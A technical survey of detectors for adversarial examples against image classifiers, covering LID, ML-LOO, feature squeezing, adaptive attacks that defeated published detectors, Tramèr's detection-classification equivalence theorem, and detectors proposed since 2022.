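Another group of detectors looks at how an image sits among others inside the network. Ma and colleagues proposed the best known of these in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018). Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. For points spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbours, and in m dimensions it gives 2^m times as many. The usual estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

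$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

If the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID estimate is 1.7. If they are at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is 8.5, because all four appear within a small increase in radius. Ma and colleagues expected higher values for adversarial examples because these leave the region where natural images lie, and the space around them extends in more directions. The detector computes an LID value at each layer of the classifier and feeds the values to a logistic regression trained on natural and adversarial examples.

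A detector that uses LID can depend on the κ of its training examples, even though LID does not measure distance to the boundary. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested LID on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples made at different confidence levels, and with examples made against a different network. They judged LID ineffective for the transferred examples. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) say that Lu's group and Athalye's both saw LID perform poorly when the confidence of the examples varied.

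### ML-LOO, and training on mixed confidence

Yang and colleagues started from feature attribution, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. Their method, leave-one-out (LOO), sets one pixel value to zero and records how far the predicted class's probability falls:

$$\phi(x)_i = F(x)_c - F(x_{(i)})_c$$

Here c is the predicted class and x₍ᵢ₎ is the image with value i set to zero. The contributions vary much more for an adversarial example near the boundary than for a natural image. The first version of the detector measures this variation with the interquartile range, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles of the contributions.

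The softmax accounts for much of this difference. With two classes, if removing a pixel lowers the margin by 0.2, the probability falls by 0.05 when the margin starts at zero, but by only 0.00001 when it starts at 10. Widely spread contributions partly reflect low confidence. Yang and colleagues found that the simple version also fails when the attacker varies κ.

To solve this, they applied the same calculation to units in the middle layers. A high-confidence example starts close to a natural image of one class and ends deep inside another, so its representation has to move from one class to the other as it passes through the network. They expected to find signs of uncertainty in the middle layers even when there were none in the output. ML-LOO, the multi-layer version, calculates the spread of contributions for each of many units and combines these spreads in a logistic regression. Each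 image needs one pass for every pixel value, or about 3,000 on CIFAR-10, but the same passes can be used for all the layers.

Yang and colleagues compared ML-LOO with LID and two other detectors. One combines Feinman's kernel density and dropout scores, and the other uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from a class average, adjusted for how much those features usually vary. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network. For the mixed tests, they drew κ at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29, so that the adversarial examples had about the same confidence as natural images.

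| Detector | Trained and tested at κ = 0 | Trained on mixed κ, tested at κ = 0 | Trained and tested on mixed κ | Trained on mixed κ, tested at κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and dropout | 62.3% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 82.9% |
| LID | 99.0% | 44.5% | 64.9% | 81.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.2% | 64.1% | 64.0% | 96.6% |
| ML-LOO | 99.5% | 71.1% | 84.0% | 98.8% |

The paper doesn't give κ for the tests in the first column, but the kernel density results there are identical to those for κ = 0 at every false-positive rate.

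LID falls from 99% to 44.5% on the κ = 0 examples when only its training data changes. A detector trained to recognize closeness to the boundary can do so easily, but one trained on a wider range of examples can lose that ability. A defender could run one detector for κ = 0 and another for higher values, but then either detector could raise a false alarm on a natural image.

All four detectors did better at κ = 50 than on the mixed examples. In the feature-squeezing results, by contrast, a higher κ always helped the attacker. Squeezing tests whether the wrong label persists when the input is disturbed, and a larger margin makes that more likely. The detectors in Yang's comparison also use the inner layers, where a much larger perturbation can leave more evidence. Raising κ far beyond the natural range to survive squeezing may therefore make an attack easier for a different detector to catch.

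ML-LOO is the best of the four on mixed examples, but it caught only 42% of them at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 25% at 1%. A detector can also have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at low false-positive rates. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, ML-LOO reached an AUROC of 95.8% with a larger network in the standard test, but caught only 7% of the Carlini-Wagner examples at a false-positive rate of 1%.

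### Examples that are too confident

A simpler response to a high κ is to set an upper limit on the margin. If natural images on some network almost always have margins between 3 and 25, the defender can flag anything outside that range. The lower limit catches examples made with κ = 0, and the upper limit catches those made with κ = 50. The rule needs only one pass and no adversarial examples, but it has to use logits instead of probabilities.

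An attacker who knows roughly how confident the network normally is can choose κ = 12 and satisfy both limits. A fixed κ could still reveal the attack over many inputs, because the attack stops almost exactly at the chosen margin and a run of images with margins just above 12 would look unusual. Drawing κ at random, as Yang and colleagues did for their mixed examples, removes that pattern.

The limits are more useful when combined with another test. Feature squeezing forces the attacker to raise κ, while an upper limit prevents κ from going too high. If most MNIST examples need κ = 40 to survive squeezing and natural margins on that network rarely exceed 30, few ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples would pass both tests. Natural images can pass both because squeezing affects them little, whereas it removes part of an adversarial perturbation. More EAD examples would pass both, since many survived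 squeezing at κ = 20.

A defender can also pair the margin with density in the last hidden layer. A natural image with a large margin usually lies among many training images of the same class, so a large margin with a low density is suspicious. An attacker then has to match both measurements, but the pairing helps only if density adds information that the margin doesn't provide. Kernel density and dropout together reached only 62% in Yang's tests at κ = 0 and on mixed examples, which fits the earlier finding that most adversarial CIFAR-10 images had a higher density than the originals.

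### How detectability changes with κ

The effect of κ varies by detector. The middle column covers κ values from about 1 to 30, and all the results come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

| Detector | κ = 0 | Intermediate κ | High κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (two-pixel calculation) | almost always caught | falls to the false-positive rate | falls below it |
| Counter-attack, L2 | AUROC 96% to 99% | not measured by Rottmann and colleagues | not measured by Rottmann and colleagues |
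| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | not measured; arithmetic suggests many misses | κ = 10: 0% to 32% evade; κ = 30: 6% to 78% evade | κ = 50: 94% to 98% evade |
| MagNet's detectors | no separate figure | 50% to 96% caught across all attacks | no separate figure |
| LID | AUROC 99% or 45%, depending on training | AUROC 65% | AUROC 82% |
| ML-LOO | AUROC 99.5% or 71%, depending on training | AUROC 84% | AUROC 99% |

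Testing only at κ = 0 is weak evidence about a detector that relies on the boundary, because the attacker can easily change κ, usually with only a modest increase in distance. Testing only at a very high κ can be just as misleading for detectors that use the inner layers. The most informative test would cover the range of margins that natural images have on the same network and report the lowest detection rate in that range and the distance the attacker needed at that margin. For counter-attacks, this would show the margin at which the nearly perfect result at κ = 0 begins to fail.

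## Attacks that include the detector, and the theoretical limit on detection, 2018 to 2022

### From a fixed attack to an adaptive one

An attacker who raises κ can get past some detectors without knowing anything about them. An adaptive attack, which is designed against a specific defence, is a harder test. Carlini and Wagner ran attacks of this kind in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that almost no inventors of defences tested them with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020.

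*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) pointed out that one successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The argument for the harder test rests on this asymmetry. Results against a fixed attack are especially weak evidence, because someone can always build a defence that stops only that attack. Tramèr and colleagues recommend moving tests with attackers who don't know about the defence to an appendix, as a sanity check.

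An adaptive test can still mislead if its attack is weak. Tramèr and colleagues picked 13 defences published at three leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all had come with adaptive tests, but better attacks reduced the accuracy of all 13 to well below what had been claimed. The researchers who developed 12 of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

### Obfuscated gradients

Defensive distillation made the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues call this effect "obfuscated gradients" when a defence's design makes it unavoidable, and they distinguish three causes.

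A gradient is "shattered" when it is missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step function. For example, the three-bit squeezer turns pixel values of 0.60 and 0.61 both into 0.57. A small change to the pixel doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. But 0.57 is close to 0.60, so an attacker can compute a usable gradient by treating the squeezer as if it left the image unchanged.

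Gradients are "stochastic" when the defence makes random choices, as dropout does, so the attacker has to average the gradient over many of those choices. Gradients can also vanish or explode in a very long computation. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, about 10⁻³⁰ of it remains.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, all supposedly able to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The six included the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), although its inventors had not really proposed it as a defence. Changes of up to about 8 brightness steps per value on CIFAR-10 reduced its accuracy to 5%. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the better one kept 47% accuracy at the same limit.

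The 2018 study also lists five signs that a search is failing for the wrong reason:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the distance sometimes fails.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- Raising the distance limit does not raise the success rate.

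Each of the five signs is a good reason to suspect gradient obfuscation, but some defences obfuscate gradients without showing them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) therefore objected, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test.

### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector that adds random noise η to an image and measures what happens to the logits. For the predicted class y and any other class i, it computes

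$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[\big(Z(x+\eta)_i-Z(x+\eta)_y\big)-\big(Z(x)_i-Z(x)_y\big)\Big]$$

This is the average amount by which noise shrinks the predicted class's lead over class i. The detector adjusts this value by what is typical for that pair of classes and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold for any i.

The test would be useless in the two-pixel example because, on a linear classifier, noise raises the lead as often as it lowers it, so the average change is zero for natural and adversarial images alike. The method depends on how the logits curve around an adversarial example. Roth and colleagues found that such an example typically lies in a narrow cone, where most random moves raise the probability of the original class, though usually not enough to change the predicted label. A detector that checked only the label would therefore miss the effect.

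They also checked whether distance to the boundary could explain their results. Their default attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps from a random start and stays within a fixed distortion limit. Its examples were on average 0.37 from the nearest boundary, compared with 0.27 for natural images, so this signal is different from the one used to detect examples made with κ = 0.

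The detector did well on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Network | Caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | wide residual network | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| PGD, L2 | seven-layer network | 96.1% | 1.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | seven-layer network | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| PGD, aware of the noise | wide residual network | 71.4% | 4.5% |
| PGD, aware of the noise | seven-layer network | 75.5% | 2.8% |

If 1 image in 1,000 were adversarial, about a third of the alarms would be correct at the rates in the first row, but only 2% would be at the rates for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The last two rows come from an adaptive attack that averaged its loss over 100 noisy copies of each image, much like the attack that beat the dropout detector in 2017. The dropout detector caught only 2% of the examples from that earlier attack, so a detection rate of 71% looked like real progress.

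Tramèr and colleagues found the flaw by writing the score as the predicted class's lead before noise minus its average lead after noise. Suppose the detector flags scores above 2, and a natural image has a lead of 10 that noise reduces to 9, for a score of 1. An example from a minimum-distance attack has a lead of about 0, which noise might reduce to -3, for a score of 3. PGD keeps raising its loss after crossing the boundary, so its example might have a lead of 40 that noise reduces to 25, for a score of 15. The detector catches the first example because it is abnormally close to the boundary, and the PGD example because it is abnormally confident.

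Averaging over noise made the PGD examples more stable but did not reduce their excessive confidence. If noise reduced a logit lead of 40 to 36, the score would still be 4. Tramèr and colleagues instead sought examples with logits like those of a natural image from another class. This alone reduced detection to 17%, or 10% for a version of the detector that uses ten kinds of noise. Once the attack also accounted for the noise, it fooled the classifier every time and the detector flagged none of its examples. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently presented a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019).

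The result applies to ordinary classifiers. It is harder to make an image imitate another class's logits on an adversarially trained network, and Tramèr and colleagues thought their attack would probably fail there. The result also doesn't measure how much extra distance an attacker needs to evade the detector. The attack could change each value by up to 8/255, which allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74, about ten times the mean distance in the 2017 study.

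### Two tests that were meant to conflict

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, combined two tests, intending that passing one would make it hard to pass the other. The first adds Gaussian noise to the image and rejects it if the predicted probabilities change too much. The second attacks the image and rejects it if changing its label takes too many gradient steps. This second test therefore flags images that are too far from the decision boundary, the opposite of Rottmann and colleagues' counter-attack, which flags images that are too close.

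A natural image usually passes both tests because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it can be close to the boundary in a few directions that a gradient search finds easily and random noise almost never does. Yu and colleagues expected an adversarial example to fail at least one test, since noise would disturb an example that had only just crossed the boundary, and one pushed further to withstand noise would take too many gradient steps to move back across it.

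The method worked very well against attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 0.03 per value, the detector caught 97.6% of PGD examples and 98.1% of those labelled CW, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The attack labelled CW used the Carlini-Wagner loss within the same fixed limit instead of minimising the distance.

For the adaptive test, Yu and colleagues raised the limit to 0.1, where the changes are often visible, and gave the attack four objectives: one to fool the classifier, one to withstand noise, and two to stay within a step of other classes. The lowest detection rate on ImageNet was 49% at a false-positive rate of 20%. Feature squeezing caught almost nothing under comparable attacks. The results also seemed to confirm the conflict between evading the noise test and evading the step-counting test. With small optimiser steps, the noise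 test alone caught 59% of PGD examples and the targeted version of the step-counting test caught 21%. With large steps, the rates were 7% and 72%.

The two-pixel example suggests why the conflict might not hold. Both tests in that example depend only on the distance to the boundary. Suppose the noise test rejects images less than 0.2 away and the step-counting test rejects those more than 0.4 away. The natural image is 0.3 away and passes both tests. So does the adversarial example made with κ = 1.5, which is 0.3 away on the other side. The range between the two limits can't be empty, because natural images have to pass. An attacker only needs to find a point in that range with the wrong label.

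Tramèr and colleagues found that such points were common on real networks. They searched the straight line between a natural image and a very confident adversarial example, and usually found an image confident enough to withstand noise and close enough to the boundary to pass the second test. Under the original limits, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections on either dataset.

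The trade-off that Yu's group measured came from their attack, which had to minimise four terms at once. That is hard, and progress on one term can easily undo progress on another. At a limit of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% of the time with the Carlini-Wagner loss. The two rates normally differ by a few points, so the large gap was one warning sign. Tramèr and colleagues traced it to the code, which used the raw gradient instead of its sign. The raw cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes when a network is confident.

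The same choice weakened the detector, because its second test counted steps of this kind. The count depended heavily on gradient size and was a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have done better with standard steps but did not test that version.

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) found a way around the difficulty of combining objectives. They evaded four more detectors, reducing the classifiers' accuracy to 0% and the detectors' AUROC to below 50%.

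### How a robust detector gives a robust classifier

Detectors kept failing one at a time, which left open whether a better one might succeed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to expect difficulty. He proved that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them correctly, apart from a factor of two in distance and the amount of computation. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier than correct classification.

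Take a classifier that can also reject its input. It is robust for a natural image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From this system, Tramèr builds a second classifier that never rejects anything. Given an input x̂, it does the following:

1. If the original system accepts x̂, output its label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, find any image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and output the label of x′. If there is none, guess.

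The second classifier is robust at distance ε/2 for every image on which the original system is robust at ε. To see why, suppose an attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the system accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other image x′, but then

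$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

The system accepted x′, and x′ is within ε of x, so its label is also correct.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in each group of three but correct only one. The receiver corrects an error by choosing the nearest valid message, much as the second classifier looks for a nearby accepted image.

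Miller and colleagues reported results for a CIFAR-10 detector that amount to 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9. By the theorem, these results imply that a classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45. The best classifier known when Tramèr wrote reached only 30% at that distance.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting every input whose predicted label changes somewhere within ε/2 of it. This detector also rejects natural images near the decision boundary, so its accuracy on natural images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

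### Fourteen published claims

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only detection rates, he estimated the share of images on which the system was robust as at least

$$1-(\text{false-positive rate}+\text{false-negative rate}+\text{classifier error})$$

The false-negative rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector misses. The estimate is conservative because an image counts twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also rejects it. The table compares some of these results with those of the best classifiers available at half the distance.

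| Detector | Dataset and norm | Distance | Claimed robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| The Odds are Odd | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 | 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
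| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu | ImageNet, L∞ | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claimed result implied a better classifier than anyone had built. The exceptions were The Odds are Odd and a detector by Jha and colleagues. None of the 14 papers had claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr concluded that either the inventors had unknowingly made one or, more plausibly, the detectors were weaker than reported.

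Raghuram and colleagues reported good detection on MNIST at an L2 distance of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. This claim was plainly impossible, because an attacker allowed that much distortion can turn one digit into another.

A weakness of the comparison is that most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treats their detection rates as estimates of the worst case, which some of the measurements don't support. A detector that catches 95% of one attack's examples contradicts the theorem only if its inventors present that rate as robustness against every attack within the distance.

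Plausible detection claims can also be false. The Odds are Odd implied robustness no better than that of existing classifiers, and the Yu detector's claim implied only two points more, yet adaptive attacks reduced detection to zero in both cases. Researchers can use the theorem to identify implausibly strong claims, but they still need attacks to test the plausible ones.

The match is much closer for certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within a given distance can succeed. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at an L∞ distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%.

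### Where the theorem stops

The theorem concerns the worst case within a distance ε, so it does not limit how well a detector can catch attackers who ignore the detector. Rottmann and colleagues' counter-attack can be almost perfect against examples made with κ = 0 without providing a robust classifier, because its performance is not guaranteed against other attacks.

The proof doesn't show that robust detection is impossible either. People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so a robust classifier can presumably exist, and therefore a robust detector can too. The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't.

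The classifier in the proof may be impossible to run. When the detector rejects an image, the classifier has to find an accepted one nearby, and for a neural network this is as hard as the searches that adversarial attacks attempt. There are too many candidates to try them all. If each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are about 10^1,466 possible images, all within an L2 distance of 0.22 of the original.

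A strong detection result could therefore mean only that a good classifier exists but needs too much computation to use. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the lower accuracy on new images seems to come from too little data, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. This argument is persuasive, but it depends on what researchers currently know and is not part of the proof.

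These results are consistent with modest gains from detection. In 2017, the adaptive attack on dropout needed a mean distance of 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Even if no better attack existed, the theorem would imply a classifier robust to about 0.55 on average, and the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison was already robust at 0.85 for 66% of images. One of the 13 defences in the 2020 study also partly held up. Its detectors used adversarial training, as the best robust classifiers do. A stronger attack lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 55% to 37% in one version and from 30% to 11% in another.

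### Attackers without gradients

Both the adaptive attacks and the theorem assume an opponent who will find the worst input within reach. Many real attackers may be unable to find it, or may not bother. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), by researchers from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, compares the research with practice. It argues that actual attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a single real attacker who had computed gradients.

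Limited access is one obstacle to attacking real systems. In the slides *2021 attacks that matter*, Carlini (2021) notes that an attacker typically doesn't know the network's design or how images are preprocessed, and can make only a limited number of queries. He adds that Lp perturbations "don't matter" for malware, since a malicious program doesn't have to stay visually similar to anything. Network intrusion detectors are even harder to attack in this way. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders normally can't query them and that the features they measure depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely.

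Real attackers may also lack a motive. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues add in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that deployed models are usually parts of larger systems, while researchers tend to study them alone.

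These are good reasons to care about detection rates against attackers who don't know about the detector, but weaker reasons to ignore adaptive attacks. People who succeed with simple tactics don't need gradients, and their behaviour is little evidence of what they would do if those tactics stopped working. Successful attacks that nobody noticed would also be missing from the record.

An attacker can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only a model's scores or labels can match gradient attacks if they run for long enough, and can beat them when a defence obscures its gradients. Such attacks need many queries, so limiting queries is a defence. It is less clear whether they work against a hidden detector. *Beware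 the Black-Box* (2020) asked whether an attacker could evade the detector in *The Odds are Odd* through queries alone, without knowing which test it used. Transfer attacks need larger changes but no queries.

Yu and colleagues made a limited claim of this kind, saying that their detector "raises the bar" for attackers without stopping them all. Tramèr and colleagues' study, which defeated the detector, gives this claim some support. In the first version of their attack, a single adversarial example took several minutes to produce because every check ran the detector's own attack again. A faster search reduced that time.

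The defender also has to do extra computation for every image. The detector took about five seconds for an average natural image, so checking a million images a day would take about 58 processors running around the clock.

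## Detectors proposed since 2022 and their results against the attack

Most earlier detectors relied on measurements from the classifier under attack. Several newer ones add a separately trained model and check whether it agrees with the classifier. A perturbation that barely fools one network often fails on another, so the second model helps detect attacks aimed at the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the second model can try to fool it too.

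### What the newer detectors measure

*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents BEYOND, a detector that uses a self-supervised network, which learns from images without labels. Training teaches the network to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture, such as rotated or recoloured ones. BEYOND makes 50 altered copies of each incoming image. It counts how many copies the network gives the same label that the classifier gave the incoming image, and how many have features close to that image's. It rejects the image if either count falls below a threshold set using only natural images. Suppose a classifier labels an adversarial picture of a dog as a frog. If the self-supervised network labels 45 of the 50 copies as dogs, at most five agree with the classifier, and BEYOND rejects the picture.

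Another detector uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. To do this, the model learns the score: for each noise level t, the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable. The expected perturbation score, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, averages this over noise levels:

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\big]$$

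Here p_t is the distribution of natural images with noise of level t added. The detector compares an image's average score with the average scores of natural images. If a pixel's natural values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, shifting the pixel by *a* from its mean gives a score of −*a*/σ². A shift of 0.02 gives −200 for a pixel that hardly varies (σ = 0.01) but only −0.2 for one that varies a lot (σ = 0.3). The score therefore magnifies changes to pixels that are nearly constant across natural images, such as those at the border of an MNIST digit.

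The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) examines an image's nearest neighbours in two spaces, one of the classifier's features and one of pixel values rounded to prime numbers. To round a pixel value, the detector multiplies it by a power of ten, drops the fraction and moves to the next prime below or above, depending on a secret bit for that pixel value. With a multiplier of 100, the natural image (0.6, 0.7) from the two-pixel example gives 60 and 70. If the bits select "down" and "up", these become 59 and 71, and the rounded image is (0.59, 0.71).

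The detector then compares the two groups of neighbours by their Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which uses only the distances within each group:

$$\text{GW}^2 = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{x,x',y,y'} \big|d(x,x') - d(y,y')\big|^2\,\gamma(x,y)\,\gamma(x',y')$$

The weights γ match points in one group to points in the other. For example, if one group has two points a distance of 1 apart and the other has two points a distance of 3 apart, the best match pairs them one to one and gives GW² = 2. An adversarial image has features typical of the wrong class although its pixels have barely changed, so the mismatch between its two neighbourhoods should be unusual. A small classifier trained on natural and adversarial images uses six measurements of this kind to decide whether an image is adversarial.

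*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector for CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a common space. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The detector compares the picture with 70 other phrases, on subjects such as animals, vehicles and food, and reduces the results to 43 features, which a small network classifies. Some of the features measure how much the responses change when the picture is slightly shifted, blurred or given a different contrast. Adding these to the basic statistics raised the share of PGD examples caught at a 5% false-positive rate from 74% to 88%. Using all the features raised it to 93%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from disturbing the image, a technique that feature squeezing also used in 2017.

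*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a second classifier, the verifier, as the detector. The verifier starts as a copy of the original classifier and then learns to label adversarial examples correctly, while the original stays unchanged. An image's suspicion score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the original classifier's label. If the original classifier labels an image "frog" and the verifier gives that label a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97.

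### High scores against attackers who ignore the detector

The table covers four of the five detectors. SVHN contains 32×32-pixel photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains 96×96-pixel photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

| Detector | Dataset | How the Carlini-Wagner attack ran | Attacker knows the detector | AUROC | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
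| BEYOND | CIFAR-10 | limit of 8/255 per value; κ and steps not in the main text | no | 99.2% | not in the main text; 91.5% at 5% |
| Prime rounding | CIFAR-10 | κ = 0; steps and distances not reported | no | not reported | not reported; 96.3% at about 2.4% |
| Response profiles | CIFAR-10 | κ = 10, c = 5, 200 steps; distances not reported | no | 97.7% to 99.95% | not reported |
| Response profiles | CIFAR-10 | settings not reported | yes | 78.6% | not reported |
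| Verifier | CIFAR-10 | 160 steps, L2 limit of 3.0; κ not reported | yes | 64.5% | 1.4% |
| Verifier | SVHN | as above | yes | 71.5% | 1.6% |
| Verifier | STL-10 | as above | yes | 87.9% | 47.2% |

BEYOND's AUROC and true-positive rate were measured on different classifiers. The 2.4% false-positive rate for prime rounding follows from the detector's accuracy of 97.0%, assuming equal numbers of natural and adversarial images. At that rate, if 1 image in 1,000 were adversarial, about 4% of the images the detector flagged would be adversarial.

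The scores are high against attackers unaware of the detector, but so were those of detectors that later failed. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the two-test detector by Yu and colleagues to zero detections with an adaptive attack. When He and colleagues tested the same detector on Carlini-Wagner examples, its AUROC was 91%, second only to BEYOND's.

BEYOND did less well on ImageNet, where it caught 77% of Carlini-Wagner examples at a 5% false-positive rate. Its self-supervised network labelled 68.3% of natural ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 80.9% for the classifier. The two must disagree on at least 12.6% of natural pictures, so the detector has to allow for considerable disagreement.

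Setting κ = 10 probably made the response-profile test easier on some datasets. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, and a class whose logit exceeds every other by 10 has a probability of at least 99.1%. CLIP is probably less certain about most natural pictures when there are 200 classes. A baseline that used only the highest class probability had an AUROC of 98.8% to 99.98% on the Tiny-ImageNet examples and beat the 43-number detector for two of the three versions of CLIP. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the same baseline scored 66% to 73%.

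### What the prime-rounding proof covers

Kaul and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, natural and adversarial images have different Gromov-Wasserstein distances. The guaranteed gap between the squared distances has the form

$$\tau = \Omega(d\,\sigma^2\epsilon^2) - O(R^2)$$

where d is the number of pixel values, ε is the largest change to any of them, σ is a constant that depends on the feature network, and R measures how widely a natural image's neighbours spread in the prime space. Halving ε cuts the first term to a quarter, while the second stays the same. For a small enough perturbation the bound falls to zero and guarantees nothing, so the proof is least useful against minimum-norm attacks. The detector may still catch their examples, as it did in the test at κ = 0, but the proof doesn't explain why.

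The rounding may not work as intended either. Kaul and colleagues expect it to absorb many small changes, so that an adversarial image stays near its original in the prime space. With a multiplier of 10,000, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is about 39 units, while neighbouring primes below 10,000 are at most 36 apart. Even a one-step change therefore always leads to a different prime. Yet average accuracy stayed at 95% to 96% for multipliers from 1,000 to 100 million, so the detector probably doesn't work by absorbing small changes. The primes did matter in another experiment, in which three other rounding schemes reduced accuracy from 94% to about 62%, though it is unclear why.

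The detector also flagged 95% of pictures rotated by 8 degrees and 96% of those with five randomly altered pixels. Kaul and colleagues count both as attacks, but a slightly tilted camera can produce a similar rotation. If a single trained detector reacts to all these changes, its false-positive rate outside the test set could be much higher than 2.4%.

### Adaptive tests by the detectors' inventors

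He and colleagues argue that BEYOND's two tests conflict because an attacker needs a large perturbation to change the labels of the altered copies but a small one to keep their features close to the original's. Yu and colleagues had made a similar argument for their detector. To support their claim, He and colleagues measured how often the gradients for the two goals would change a pixel value in opposite directions. In one set of experiments, the share ranged from 56% at the smallest distortion limit to 49% at the largest. Two unrelated gradients would do so for about half the values, so the measurements suggest that the goals are nearly independent and an attacker can pursue both.

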